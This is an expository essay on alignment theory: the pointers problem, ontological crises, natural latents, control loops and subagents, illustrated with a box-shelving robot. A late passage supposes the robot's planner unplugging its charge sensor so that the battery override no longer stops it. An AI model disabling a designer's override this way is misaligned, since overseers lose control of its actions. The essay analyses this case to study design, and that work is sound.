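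A stranger's happiness is at least real. Wentworth's harder example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do for this person. Wentworth's formal version of the pointers problem therefore leaves open whether any function of the variables in the environment, or in another world model, corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" would mean. Wentworth thinks "tree" does correspond to something, because trees form a repeating pattern. Examining one tree gives information about others, and an alien with a very different world model could notice this too.

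The robot's variable *B*, "boxes shelved", refers to something in the world less clearly than "tree" does but more clearly than "ghost" does. If the warehouse switches to sacks, *B* is clearly 0. If the supplier starts shrink-wrapping cartons in packs of six, it is unclear whether a pack on the shelf makes *B* equal to 1 or 6. The robot's past successes don't settle this, because when every carton came singly, "carton" and "thing that moves in one piece" picked out the same objects. The variable fails more completely if the warehouse starts storing soft foam that workers cut up and press together to order. There is then no good answer to how many boxes are on the shelf, but the camera software still produces a number and the utility function still multiplies it by ten.

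### The stamp collector

The number in memory exists whatever is on the shelf, but Nate Soares, who writes about AI alignment, tells a parable against concluding from this that the robot really cares about the number. Some naive philosophers find a robot that always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps. Then they discover that it is run by a computer that builds a model of the world from a few sensors. They decide that the robot cannot be collecting stamps, because the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

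Soares finds two mistakes here. First, the philosophers imagine something like a little person inside the robot who controls the memory but not the inventory. But the program has no more "true access" to the register that holds the counter than to the stamps, and changing either one means changing the physical world. Second, the philosophers explain why the robot chooses stamps by saying that it chooses a high counter, which leaves choosing unexplained. A proper explanation would describe how the program predicts the number of stamps each action leads to and outputs the action with the highest prediction.

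Soares grants that someone could build a robot that maximises its counter, but says an experiment can distinguish it from one that maximises stamps. In the parable, someone offers the robot a choice between one stamp and having ten added to its counter without getting a stamp. The robot takes the stamp, even when the alternative is to set the counter to its maximum. The philosophers respond by inventing more inner quantities, such as the "stampyness" of refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter. Soares thinks people make the same mistake when they insist that a mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child must have done it for pleasure.

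We can try the experiment on the shelving robot by installing a button that takes one minute to press and adds ten to its box counter. The near box still scores 7. What the robot does depends on how the programmer built its world model:

| World model | Input to the utility function | Score for the button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate variables for boxes and counter | boxes | 0 − 1 = −1 | near box |
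| separate variables for boxes and counter | counter | 100 − 1 = 99 | button |
| one variable for both | that variable | 100 − 1 = 99 | button |

The robot that ignores the button shows that Soares is right, because it pursues something on the shelf even though its utility function is in its memory. The philosophers imagined the robot that has separate variables and presses the button.

The robot with a single variable is harder to describe because it treats the counter reading as the number of boxes. One observer could say that it wanted a high counter reading, and another that it wanted boxes and wrongly expected the button to produce ten of them. Until someone installed the button, the variable had gone up with both the reading and the number of boxes, and nothing in the program favours either description. Soares's argument refutes the claim that a robot must want something in its own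 memory, but we can't use it to work out what this robot wants.

### When the world model changes

If an engineer gave that robot a better world model, with separate variables for boxes and the counter, she would have to decide which of them earns the ten points. This is a small case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

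An agent that valued only its own sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for them.

His own method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a map *φ* that assigns to each new state *s* an old state, or a mixture of old states with probabilities. The utility of the new state is then the average

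$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

To find *φ*, he also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give about what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show:

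$$\varphi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \varphi \approx T_1^x \qquad\qquad A_0\, \varphi \approx A_1$$

The same should hold if the two models are swapped. A program starts with random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program found several different solutions, of which the best in ten runs was:

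| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end corresponds to the old right end, so cell 5 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. De Blanc considers this the most natural answer, but he allows that one could argue for standing one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

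The middle cell doesn't matter for that goal, but it would for others. If the old utilities had been 0, 10, 20 and 30 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 10, about 15, 20 and 30, which looks sensible. If the old model had given 10 to cell 2 because of a heater and −10 to cell 3 because of a draught, the new middle cell would get about 0. Whether it is pleasant to stand there depends on the heater and the draught, but the map doesn't include either. It matches states by how they respond to the agent's actions and what the agent's sensors detect, not by the programmer's reasons for valuing them.

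De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Another problem is that the program always returns the best map it can find, however bad. Abram Demski raises this worry about translation in general in a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post, also called *The Pointers Problem*. If two world models have no good translation between them, he would like an AI system to fail gracefully instead of relying on the least bad one.

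### Building the map in from the start

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, notes how similar Wentworth's problem is to de Blanc's. She thinks Wentworth's post neglects learning. A person does not have a fixed world model, or if they do, it is better to think of it as a prior, meaning a set of hypotheses with starting probabilities. The utility function then has to apply to every hypothesis the person might come to accept.

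Kosoy proposes to guarantee this by design. The agent has one fixed ontological model, with a set of states, a starting state, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward *r* for each state. The rules can be loose, so that they allow a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would give a single number. Every hypothesis has its own states, which can be much more detailed, and comes with an interpretation map *ι* from those states to the states of the ontological model. The map has to send the hypothesis's starting state to the ontological model's starting state. It also has to respect the rules, so that whatever the hypothesis predicts is, after translation, something the ontological model allows. The reward for a detailed state *s* is then

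$$R(s) = r(\iota(s))$$

The shelving robot's ontological model might contain only a number of boxes, which a trip can increase by any amount with any probability, and a reward of ten points per box. One hypothesis could describe every carton by its size, weight and position, with a map that counts the cartons on the shelf. The robot could learn a lot about cartons without changing what earns points.

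But the robot cannot always learn the map itself. Suppose two hypotheses agree about every physical detail and every future camera image, but one has a map that counts cartons and the other has one that counts the shrink-wrapped packs of six. If a pack replaces the far pallet, the trip there scores 0.6 × 60 − 6 = 30 if cartons count and 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0 if packs do. If the robot gives the carton hypothesis probability *p*, the trip's expected utility is 30*p*, and the robot prefers it to the near box when *p* is above 7/30, or about 0.23. No observation can change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, so the choice depends on a number that the programmer put into the prior, perhaps without thinking about packs. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when different hypotheses predict the same observations.

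She also considers how a second agent, such as an AI assistant, could serve the first. The assistant would need the user's prior as well as the user's utility function, because otherwise its actions would not look rational to the user. Kosoy says it could still do better than the user because it has different ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer.

The proposal's drawback is that the ontological model never changes. An agent whose ontological model requires ghosts can consider only hypotheses in which something plays the part of a ghost. Demski thinks Wentworth's ghost example is harmless as it stands, since a person may already know how they would value a world without ghosts, and a helper could go by that. He therefore offers a harder version, in which a person is honest, works hard and doesn't murder relatives mainly to please the ghosts of their ancestors.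 On learning that there are no ghosts, this person could keep the values and drop the explanation, give up everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They also would not trust their first reaction. A robot built to Kosoy's design never faces this decision, because its interpretation maps already contain an answer, whether or not it is a good one.

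### Natural latents

De Blanc's method and Kosoy's both depend on having a good map, and neither shows when one exists. A partial answer comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They assume that each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects *X*₁ with *X*₂. They then ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions:

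- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Someone who measures any moderately large chunk of the gas learns the temperature of the whole. Once they know it, learning the exact state of the molecules in one chunk gives them almost no further information about the molecules in another chunk some distance away.

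In outline, the proof is that Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects *X*₁ with *X*₂, so it must contain any information the two share. *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain enough information to determine Λ, so Bob's variable determines Λ too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that natural latents are the only variables for which Alice has this guarantee. Bob can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially accounts for the connection between them. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

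Suppose the shelf has a scale under it. Let *X*₁ be the camera image, *X*₂ the scale's reading, and Λ whether there is a box in a certain place. If the image and the reading are each enough to determine Λ, redundancy holds. A physicist might describe the shelf purely in terms of atoms. As long as her description explains why the camera and the scale agree, some function of her variables equals the robot's variable. The function may be enormously complicated, but its existence isn't up to her. That function is a better candidate for what the robot's variable refers to than the number in its memory, because it doesn't depend on how the robot stores the number.

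For the physicist to work out the robot's variable from hers, the robot's variable only needs to be redundant. Mediation matters for the other direction. Suppose the robot's variable records only whether a box is there, and larger boxes both look bigger and weigh more. The image then helps to predict the weight even when the robot's variable is known, so mediation fails. The physicist can still work out the robot's variable from hers, but the robot can't work out the size of the box from its variable, even though the camera and the scale both reveal it. When two agents each have a natural latent for the same observables, each can work out the other's.

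In practice the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable misses mediation by *ε*<sub>med</sub> and Alice's misses redundancy by at most *ε*<sub>red</sub> for each observable, then the uncertainty about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's is at most

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

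Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

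The guarantee can be very weak for a robot with ordinary sensors. A trip to the near box succeeds nine times in ten, so before looking there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the box is on the shelf. With the imperfect camera described earlier, about 0.20 bits remain. If the scale is no better, the bound is 0.39 bits, not much less than the 0.47 bits before looking. If the camera and the scale are each wrong only once in a thousand times, the bound falls to about 0.02 bits. Translation may still be possible when the bound is weak, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

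Another kind of roughness concerns how much detail a variable can have. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where "∃" means "there exists", gives the example of a bathroom in which the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, neither helps you predict the other. If you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know how many degrees it is. The exact temperature is therefore only a "stochastic" natural latent. If both signals change at about the same temperature, though, each determines whether the room is above or below that point. The post's general proof that such a coarser variable always exists contained an invalid step, and a new proof replaced it in August 2026. A utility function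 that took away a point per degree would thus depend on more detail than these two signals guarantee can be translated.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the error bound does not cover disagreement about them. De Blanc's agent changes its predictions when it learns that the corridor has five cells, but it could still use the theorem for any pair of observables on which its old and new models agree.

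A separate question is whether ordinary concepts are natural latents at all. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the literature for relying on a few loosely worked examples such as gases, dogs and trees. It proposes a list of test cases, from balls, oranges and an enclosed gas to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet work through any of them. One commenter doubts that "chair" would pass, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

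"Box" may be a similar case. The programmer probably thinks of a box as something that holds goods for a customer. A carton full of rubbish can look and weigh the same as one waiting for delivery, so the robot can tell from its camera and scale whether a carton is on the shelf, but not whether it is a box in her sense. So the robot's variable could be a natural latent that translates perfectly into any other world model, and the robot would still earn ten points for shelving the rubbish.

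## Does a part with its own control loop have a goal of its own?

The planner is the part of the robot's program that scores the trips and picks one, but other parts also push the world towards particular states. Wentworth mentioned that his robot might have subsystems with their own control loops. The shelving robot would need several, to keep its speed, arm position and battery charge near set values. If holding a quantity near a set value is enough for having a goal, then the robot has goals that are not in its utility function, and some of them may interfere with the goal that is.

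### How a speed controller works

When the planner picks the near box, it doesn't work out how hard the motor should push. It sends a reference value, say 1 metre per second, to a speed controller. The controller measures the speed, subtracts it from the reference value and drives the wheels in proportion to the difference. Once the speed has settled, it satisfies

$$y = K(r - y) + d$$

Here *y* is the speed, *r* is the reference value and *K* is the gain, which sets how strongly the motor responds to an error. The term *K*(*r* − *y*) is the speed that the motor supplies, and *d* is the disturbance, meaning the speed that everything else adds or takes away. Solving for *y* gives

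$$y = \frac{K r + d}{1 + K}$$

With *K* = 9 and *r* = 1, the robot travels at 0.90 m/s on a level floor. It never reaches 1 m/s, because at that speed the error would be zero and the motor would supply nothing. On a slope that would by itself reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s, the robot slows only to 0.85 m/s, because the motor raises its contribution from 0.90 to 1.35 m/s. If the motor always supplied 0.90 m/s, the robot would slow to 0.40 m/s.

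A higher gain holds the speed more tightly. At *K* = 99, the robot would travel at 0.99 m/s and lose only 0.005 m/s on the slope. But a high gain can make the robot lurch, because the wheels take time to respond. Suppose that between measurements the speed moves 5 percent of the way towards the value given by the right-hand side of the first equation. With a gain of 9, a robot starting from rest then moves at 0.45, 0.675, 0.79 and so on up to 0.90 m/s. If the controller measures less often, so that the speed moves 25 percent of the way each time, the speeds are 2.25, −1.125 and 3.94 m/s, and the swings keep growing.

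Engineers used control loops long before they had computers. *The Things We Do*, in its chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*, traces them back to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, and explains the principle with a toilet cistern. When the water is low, a float sinks and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. We can say that the valve turns itself off, as long as we remember that the water is one of the causes.

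### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes that purpose, in both machines and animals, consists of loops of this kind. It classifies an object's behaviour purely by its inputs and outputs. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the remaining distance from the goal controls it as it happens. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal from the goal reduces any output that would overshoot it.

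A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it can equally well be fired at random. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls the purpose of a torpedo that steers towards its target intrinsic. The paper defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. It concedes that this wording is vague, but denies that purpose is always a matter of interpretation. When someone lifts a glass of water to their mouth, they select that result rather than a list of muscle contractions, which the paper calls a physiological fact.

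A machine that overshoots a moving light gets a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots again and swings more and more widely, like the speed controller that measures too seldom. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, are asked to lift a glass, their hands swing in much the same way and spill the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

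Under their 1943 classification, the speed controller, the simplest part of the shelving robot, oddly has a better claim to a purpose than the planner, which has an explicit goal in its utility function. The speed controller is teleological because the error governs it from moment to moment. The planner picks a trip and sends the robot off, and nothing about the box affects the choice after that. In this respect the planner resembles their example of a snake that strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement.

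Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step of the argument in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). He noted that under its definition of behaviour, a still object exhibits behaviour if the things around it move. Its definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which appears once and is never defined. Taylor also pointed out that a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, so it would have to count as purposeful, as would a roulette wheel that someone had fixed a weight to.

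Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that purpose has to be recognisable from what an object does, without studying its structure. They accepted the weighted roulette wheel and a compass needle as passive objects that behave purposefully. To show why structure should not matter, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or sensors steered it.

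The broken clock is a good objection to their broad definition of purpose, but not to the narrower one that requires feedback. If someone moves the stopped clock's hands to three, they stay there, whereas the speed controller counteracts whatever slows the robot down. Taylor's more lasting worry was about how an observer can identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who built it. A torpedo may be heading for a ship, for the noise of the ship's engines, or for a certain reading on its own sensor, and a successful run reaches all three, so it doesn't show which one was the goal.

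In 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry granted that a thermostat's responses offset changes in the room, but he saw no sense in saying that they occur *in order to* offset those changes. He would say that only of an animal that tries one action after another until something works, because the animal then has a standard of success separate from any of the actions it tries. The speed controller has no such separate standard. It can only change how hard the motor pushes, and if the wheel is stuck behind a pallet, it will keep pushing.

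### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more interested in when it helps to speak of purpose than in what purpose is. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if one does it conservatively. His simplest case is a thermostat with only three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot or OK. It has no other beliefs, even about what a room is, and its one goal is for the room to be OK.

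McCarthy preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because if a mind is defined by most of the qualities of a human mind, machines don't have one and the inquiry ends there. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing thoughts to it, but he thought that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system at two because we can manage without zero and one.

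He also found an everyday example of the practice in the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned customers not to put its control on a radiator because it would then "think" the whole room was hot and let the bed get cold. This is a convenient way to describe a mistake, because a customer can work out that a cold windowsill is a bad place too without knowing anything about the circuit.

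The speed controller can be mistaken in the same way. If it measures speed by counting turns of the wheel, then on a wet patch where the wheels slip it registers 0.90 m/s when the robot is hardly moving. An engineer can predict this error just as easily from the position of the sensor as from a false belief, and the controller's rule is so short that the agents-and-devices measure would probably class the controller as a device. McCarthy's argument supports calling the reference value a goal when that helps someone, which is weaker than claiming that the controller has a purpose of its own. Steiner could accept the weaker claim without changing anything he says about people.

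### Can a part want anything?

A speed controller is also only a part of the robot, and some philosophers think that this alone makes it the wrong kind of thing to have a goal. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse brain scientists of a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) compares the brain to the works of a clock. The clock keeps time, but the small pulley inside it that evens out the pull of the spring does not. In the same way, they argue, the person rather than the brain wants, thinks and decides.

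They accept that some words that describe a whole also apply to its parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But they argue that a belief or a want needs some behaviour that would show it. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there shows that she thinks it is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't look for the cat or seem puzzled when it finds no cat.

Dennett's reply, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that it is a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He thinks the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words. A young child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor before she knows what doctors do, and a part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. The usual worry is that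 this explains a person by smaller persons inside, each of whom then needs explaining. Psychologists avoid this by giving each part a simpler job than the whole, and dividing those jobs again until ordinary mechanisms can do them. The speed controller is at the bottom of such a series, since it does only one subtraction and one multiplication.

Bennett and Hacker reply that the child at least asserts things, and can point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is. A brain, they say, is "sort of" a believer only in the way that it is sort of an ocean, since it has brain waves. They think that explanations built from half-beliefs only half make sense. They also argue that a computer doesn't literally calculate or remember, any more than a filing cabinet does. This is a separate objection, which would hold even if nobody confused a part with a whole. By their reasoning, saying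 that the shelving robot wants boxes on the shelf is one mistake, and saying that its speed controller wants to go at 1 m/s adds a second, because it treats a part of the robot as if it were the whole.

The point about parts and wholes is weaker for machines than for brains. A thermostat in a shop is a complete device, and an electrician can make it part of a heating system without altering anything inside it. It would be strange if saying that the thermostat has a goal made sense before it was installed but not afterward. Bennett and Hacker would reject that description in both cases, but before installation they would have to rely on their objection about machines, which applies equally to the whole robot. So their argument gives no reason to think that the planner has a goal and the speed controller doesn't.

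They do have a good case against the word "want". An engineer who knows the reference value, the measured quantity and the gain loses nothing by dropping it. But she still has to say which quantity the controller holds steady, and that can be hard to guess.

### Finding out what a loop controls

William Powers spent several decades on this problem. Powers (1978) described two extremes in psychology. B. F. Skinner thought that outside forces acting on a mechanism make it seem spontaneous, while Abraham Maslow wrote of "self-actualizing" people with higher motives. Powers placed himself between them, along with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. According to his perceptual control theory, behaviour is how an organism keeps its perceptions near certain reference values. *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of his papers, opens with an early two-part statement of the theory, "A General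 Feedback Theory of Human Behavior".

In this theory the loops form a hierarchy, and the output of a higher loop is the reference value of a lower one. Suppose the shelving robot has a higher loop that controls its distance from the shelf by setting the reference value of its speed controller to half a metre per second for every metre that remains. The reference value is 1 m/s at 2 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre, so the robot slows down as it approaches the shelf. The higher loop affects the motor only through the speed controller. Powers thought that people work in the same way. Someone keeping a car in its lane sets reference values for the angle of the steering wheel, and those set reference values for the effort in the arms. This would explain how a person lifting a glass can select a result and not a set of muscle contractions.

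To find out what a system controls, Powers proposed what he called the test for the controlled variable. Applied to the robot's speed, it goes as follows:

1. Guess what the system is controlling, for example the robot's speed over the floor.
2. Choose a disturbance and work out what it would do to that quantity if nothing opposed it. The slope would take off 0.5 m/s.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the result. If the speed falls by the full 0.5, the guess is wrong. In fact it falls by 0.05.
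4. Find what is opposing the disturbance, which here is the extra push from the motor.
5. Find out how the system senses the quantity, and block the sensor. Control should then fail.
6. Try disturbances that would affect the guessed quantity but not its rivals.

In the last step, the robot drives on a polished floor where its wheels slip. It loses a fifth of its speed, but the wheels keep turning at the same rate and the motor doesn't compensate. The controlled quantity is therefore the wheels' rate of turning rather than the robot's speed over the floor, and the two go together only when the tyres grip. Steiner made the same kind of discovery about the thermostat and the blocked vents, but here the revisions lead to a definite answer instead of making the goal disappear.

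The test also rules out the stone that supposedly wants to stay where it is, because a stone pushed a metre moves the full metre. A marble in a bowl is a harder case because it rolls back when pushed. But all the energy for its return comes from the push, so the 1943 requirement of active behaviour excludes it.

The reference value is slightly harder to pin down than the controlled quantity. The robot travels at 0.90 m/s on a level floor, and an observer might take that to be what the loop is set to. Powers identifies the reference value with the level at which the system stops making any effort. If the robot goes down a slope steep enough to roll it along at 1 m/s, the motor supplies nothing, and on a steeper slope it brakes. But this relies on treating zero effort as special, because

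$$9(1 - y) = 9(0.9 - y) + 0.9$$

The right-hand side describes a controller with a reference value of 0.90 and a motor that always adds an extra 0.90. This controller behaves identically to the one on the left-hand side. An engineer can tell which description is correct by opening the controller and checking whether it subtracts from a stored 1. An observer who can't open it can say only that the first description is simpler.

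Most of the evidence for the theory comes from tracking tasks. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor level with a fixed mark, while a computer pushes the cursor up and down in a smooth, unpredictable way. The person sees this disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Yet the hand's movements nearly mirror the disturbance, while the cursor's small movements predict them poorly. The loop equation shows how this can happen. With the mark at 0 and a gain of 9, a disturbance that would push the cursor up by 10 centimetres leaves it only 1 centimetre too high, because the hand offsets the other 9. With a gain of 99, the remaining error is 1 millimetre, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of hand tremor.

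This is impressive as an account of tracking, but the experimenter has told the person where to keep the cursor. The task therefore shows how people hold to a reference value, and very little about where their goals come from. The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke made a related criticism in 2003. A runner who meets her target time usually sets herself a faster one. A system that only reduced errors would stop there, they argued, whereas people deliberately create new gaps between what they have and what they want. On Powers's theory, a higher loop could have raised the target, for example one that holds her sense of getting better near some level, though control of such a sense is much harder to test for than control of a cursor. The same question then arises about where the higher loop's reference value comes from, and at the top of the hierarchy the theory has to rely on values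 that people inherit, such as those for the state of the body.

The planner also fits the theory badly. A control loop works to bring a quantity to a reference value. The planner is a maximiser, so it has no reference value, and no number of boxes would make it stop.

### Robots with no planner in charge

Some engineers have built robots without a central planner. Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) describes a robot whose control system consists of layers that all run at once. The lowest layer keeps the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it look for distant places and head for them. A higher layer can replace the signals going into a lower one or block those coming out, but the lower layer keeps running. If the higher layers fail, the robot still avoids obstacles.

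Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from desks. One part drove the robot up to anything shaped like a can. The part that ran the arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can was there. No component had the goal of collecting cans, or even kept track of whether the robot was collecting one, although anyone watching would have said that Herbert wanted the can.

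In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks concluded that such a robot is a collection of competing behaviours with no central representation or central control, and that only the observer attributes either to it. He held that the robot's purposes are implicit in what each layer does.

This is convincing about Herbert, which has nothing like the shelving robot's ten points per box and so no number that an engineer could change to make a can worth more. But it doesn't show that every central goal is an observer's invention. The shelving robot has a planner as well as control loops, so whether to describe it as having one goal or several depends on how they are connected.

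### Three loops in one robot

The planner supplies the speed controller's reference value. For a box of glasses, the planner might send 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the controller would hold the robot near the new speed just as firmly. An observer who had concluded from a week of sturdier boxes that the controller's goal was 1 m/s would now predict its behaviour wrongly. The test can reveal the controller's definite task at each moment, but that task is a means to something the planner has chosen. The planner's scores, not anything in the controller, explain why the reference value changed.

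The battery loop is different, because the programmer gave it a fixed reference value of 20 percent and the power to override the planner. Suppose the charge falls to 19 percent. The planner scores the near box at 7, the far pallet at 6 and staying put at 0. The dock is five minutes away and has no box, so going there scores −5. The battery loop sends the robot to the dock anyway.

The charging loop has the best claim of any of the robot's loops to a goal of its own. It passes Powers's test, since a heavier load drains the battery faster and the robot docks sooner. The utility function doesn't include charge, and no score would change what the loop does. The programmer presumably added the loop to get more boxes shelved, since a robot with a flat battery shelves none. A planner that looked a week ahead would also send the robot to charge, but perhaps only at 4 percent, when it had just enough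 power left to reach the dock. Between 4 and 20 percent, the loop would still send the robot to the dock when shelving more boxes would score higher.

Loops can also conflict with each other. Suppose that a second controller, meant to protect the gearbox, tries to hold the wheels at 0.4 m/s with the same gain of 9 while the speed controller tries to hold them at 1. The speed then settles where

$$y = 9(1 - y) + 9(0.4 - y) = 18(0.7 - y)$$

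which is about 0.66 m/s. The right-hand side is the equation for a single controller with a gain of 18 and a reference value of 0.7. An observer who ran the test on the wheels would find a well-regulated speed, and would conclude that something in the robot was set to 0.7. Nothing is. The speed controller is trying to add about 3.03 m/s while the other takes off 2.37. If each controller works through a motor of its own, the wasted effort will show up as heat and as a battery that drains too fast. If both merely send numbers to the same motor, which adds them up, there is no outward sign of a conflict at all.

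### What happens when someone removes the battery loop

We can describe the robot at 19 percent charge in two ways. In the first, it picks the trip that scores highest on the coded utility function, unless the charge is below 20 percent, when an override makes it dock. In the second, the whole machine maximises a different utility function that also takes charge into account. For example, this function might subtract 50 points for doing anything except docking when the charge is below 20 percent. The near box then scores −43, the far pallet −44 and staying put −50, so docking scores highest at −5.

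| Situation at 19 percent charge | Coded function plus override | Whole-machine function | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the usual trips | docks | docks | docks |
| twenty boxes on the far pallet | docks | fetches the pallet | docks |
| battery loop removed | fetches the near box | docks | fetches the near box |

With twenty boxes, the far pallet scores 0.6 × 200 − 6 − 50 = 64 under the whole-machine function, so the boxes outweigh the penalty. The real robot docks anyway, because the override doesn't depend on scores. Someone who favours the whole-machine description can repair it by making the penalty too large for any number of boxes to outweigh. The two descriptions then agree about everything the robot does while it is intact.

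The coded function with an override and the whole-machine function still predict different behavior once an engineer disconnects the battery loop. The first gives the right prediction as soon as the engineer deletes the override from the description, while the second gives the wrong one. A defender of the whole-machine function can consistently reply that removing the loop gave the robot a new utility function, much as brain surgery might change what a person wants. But the original function doesn't show which of its terms depend on which component, so the defender has to work out the new one by watching the altered robot's choices and can't predict them beforehand.

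The result would be reversed for a robot whose programmer had written the penalty into the utility function itself and installed no battery loop. The whole-machine function would then be the one written in the code. This robot would fetch the twenty boxes if the penalty were 50, and it would have no override to remove.

The difference between these designs would matter more if the planner's world model covered the battery loop and the planner could unplug the charge sensor in one minute while the charge was still above 20 percent. In the robot with the override, unplugging the sensor would lose one point but turn a trip worth −5 into one worth 7, so the planner would do it unless it looked far enough ahead to foresee a flat battery. In the robot with the penalty in its utility function, unplugging the sensor would have no such benefit, because the penalty depends on the charge itself and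 the planner would still expect it.

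## When do several subsystems make one agent with one goal?

In the last section the programmer let the battery loop overrule the planner. Suppose she now lets neither overrule the other. The robot holds a plan for its shift, and two subagents evaluate every proposed change. One scores plans only by how many boxes they will put on the shelf, and the other only by how much charge the battery will have at the end. The robot switches plans when at least one subagent gains and neither loses.

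### Boxes against charge

The robot starts with a plan that shelves 4 boxes and leaves 30 percent charge. It will switch to plan X, which shelves 5 boxes and leaves 60 percent, or to plan Y, which shelves 7 and leaves 40 percent, because each is better than the first plan on both counts. It will then refuse to switch from X to Y, which would leave 20 points less charge, or from Y to X, which would shelve two fewer boxes. So the plan it ends up with depends on which one it was offered first.

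Now add a slightly better version of X, called X⁺ = (5, 65%). The robot responds to offers as follows:

| Plan it has | Offered X | Offered X⁺ | Offered Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | switches | refuses |
| X⁺ | refuses | – | refuses |
| Y | refuses | refuses | – |

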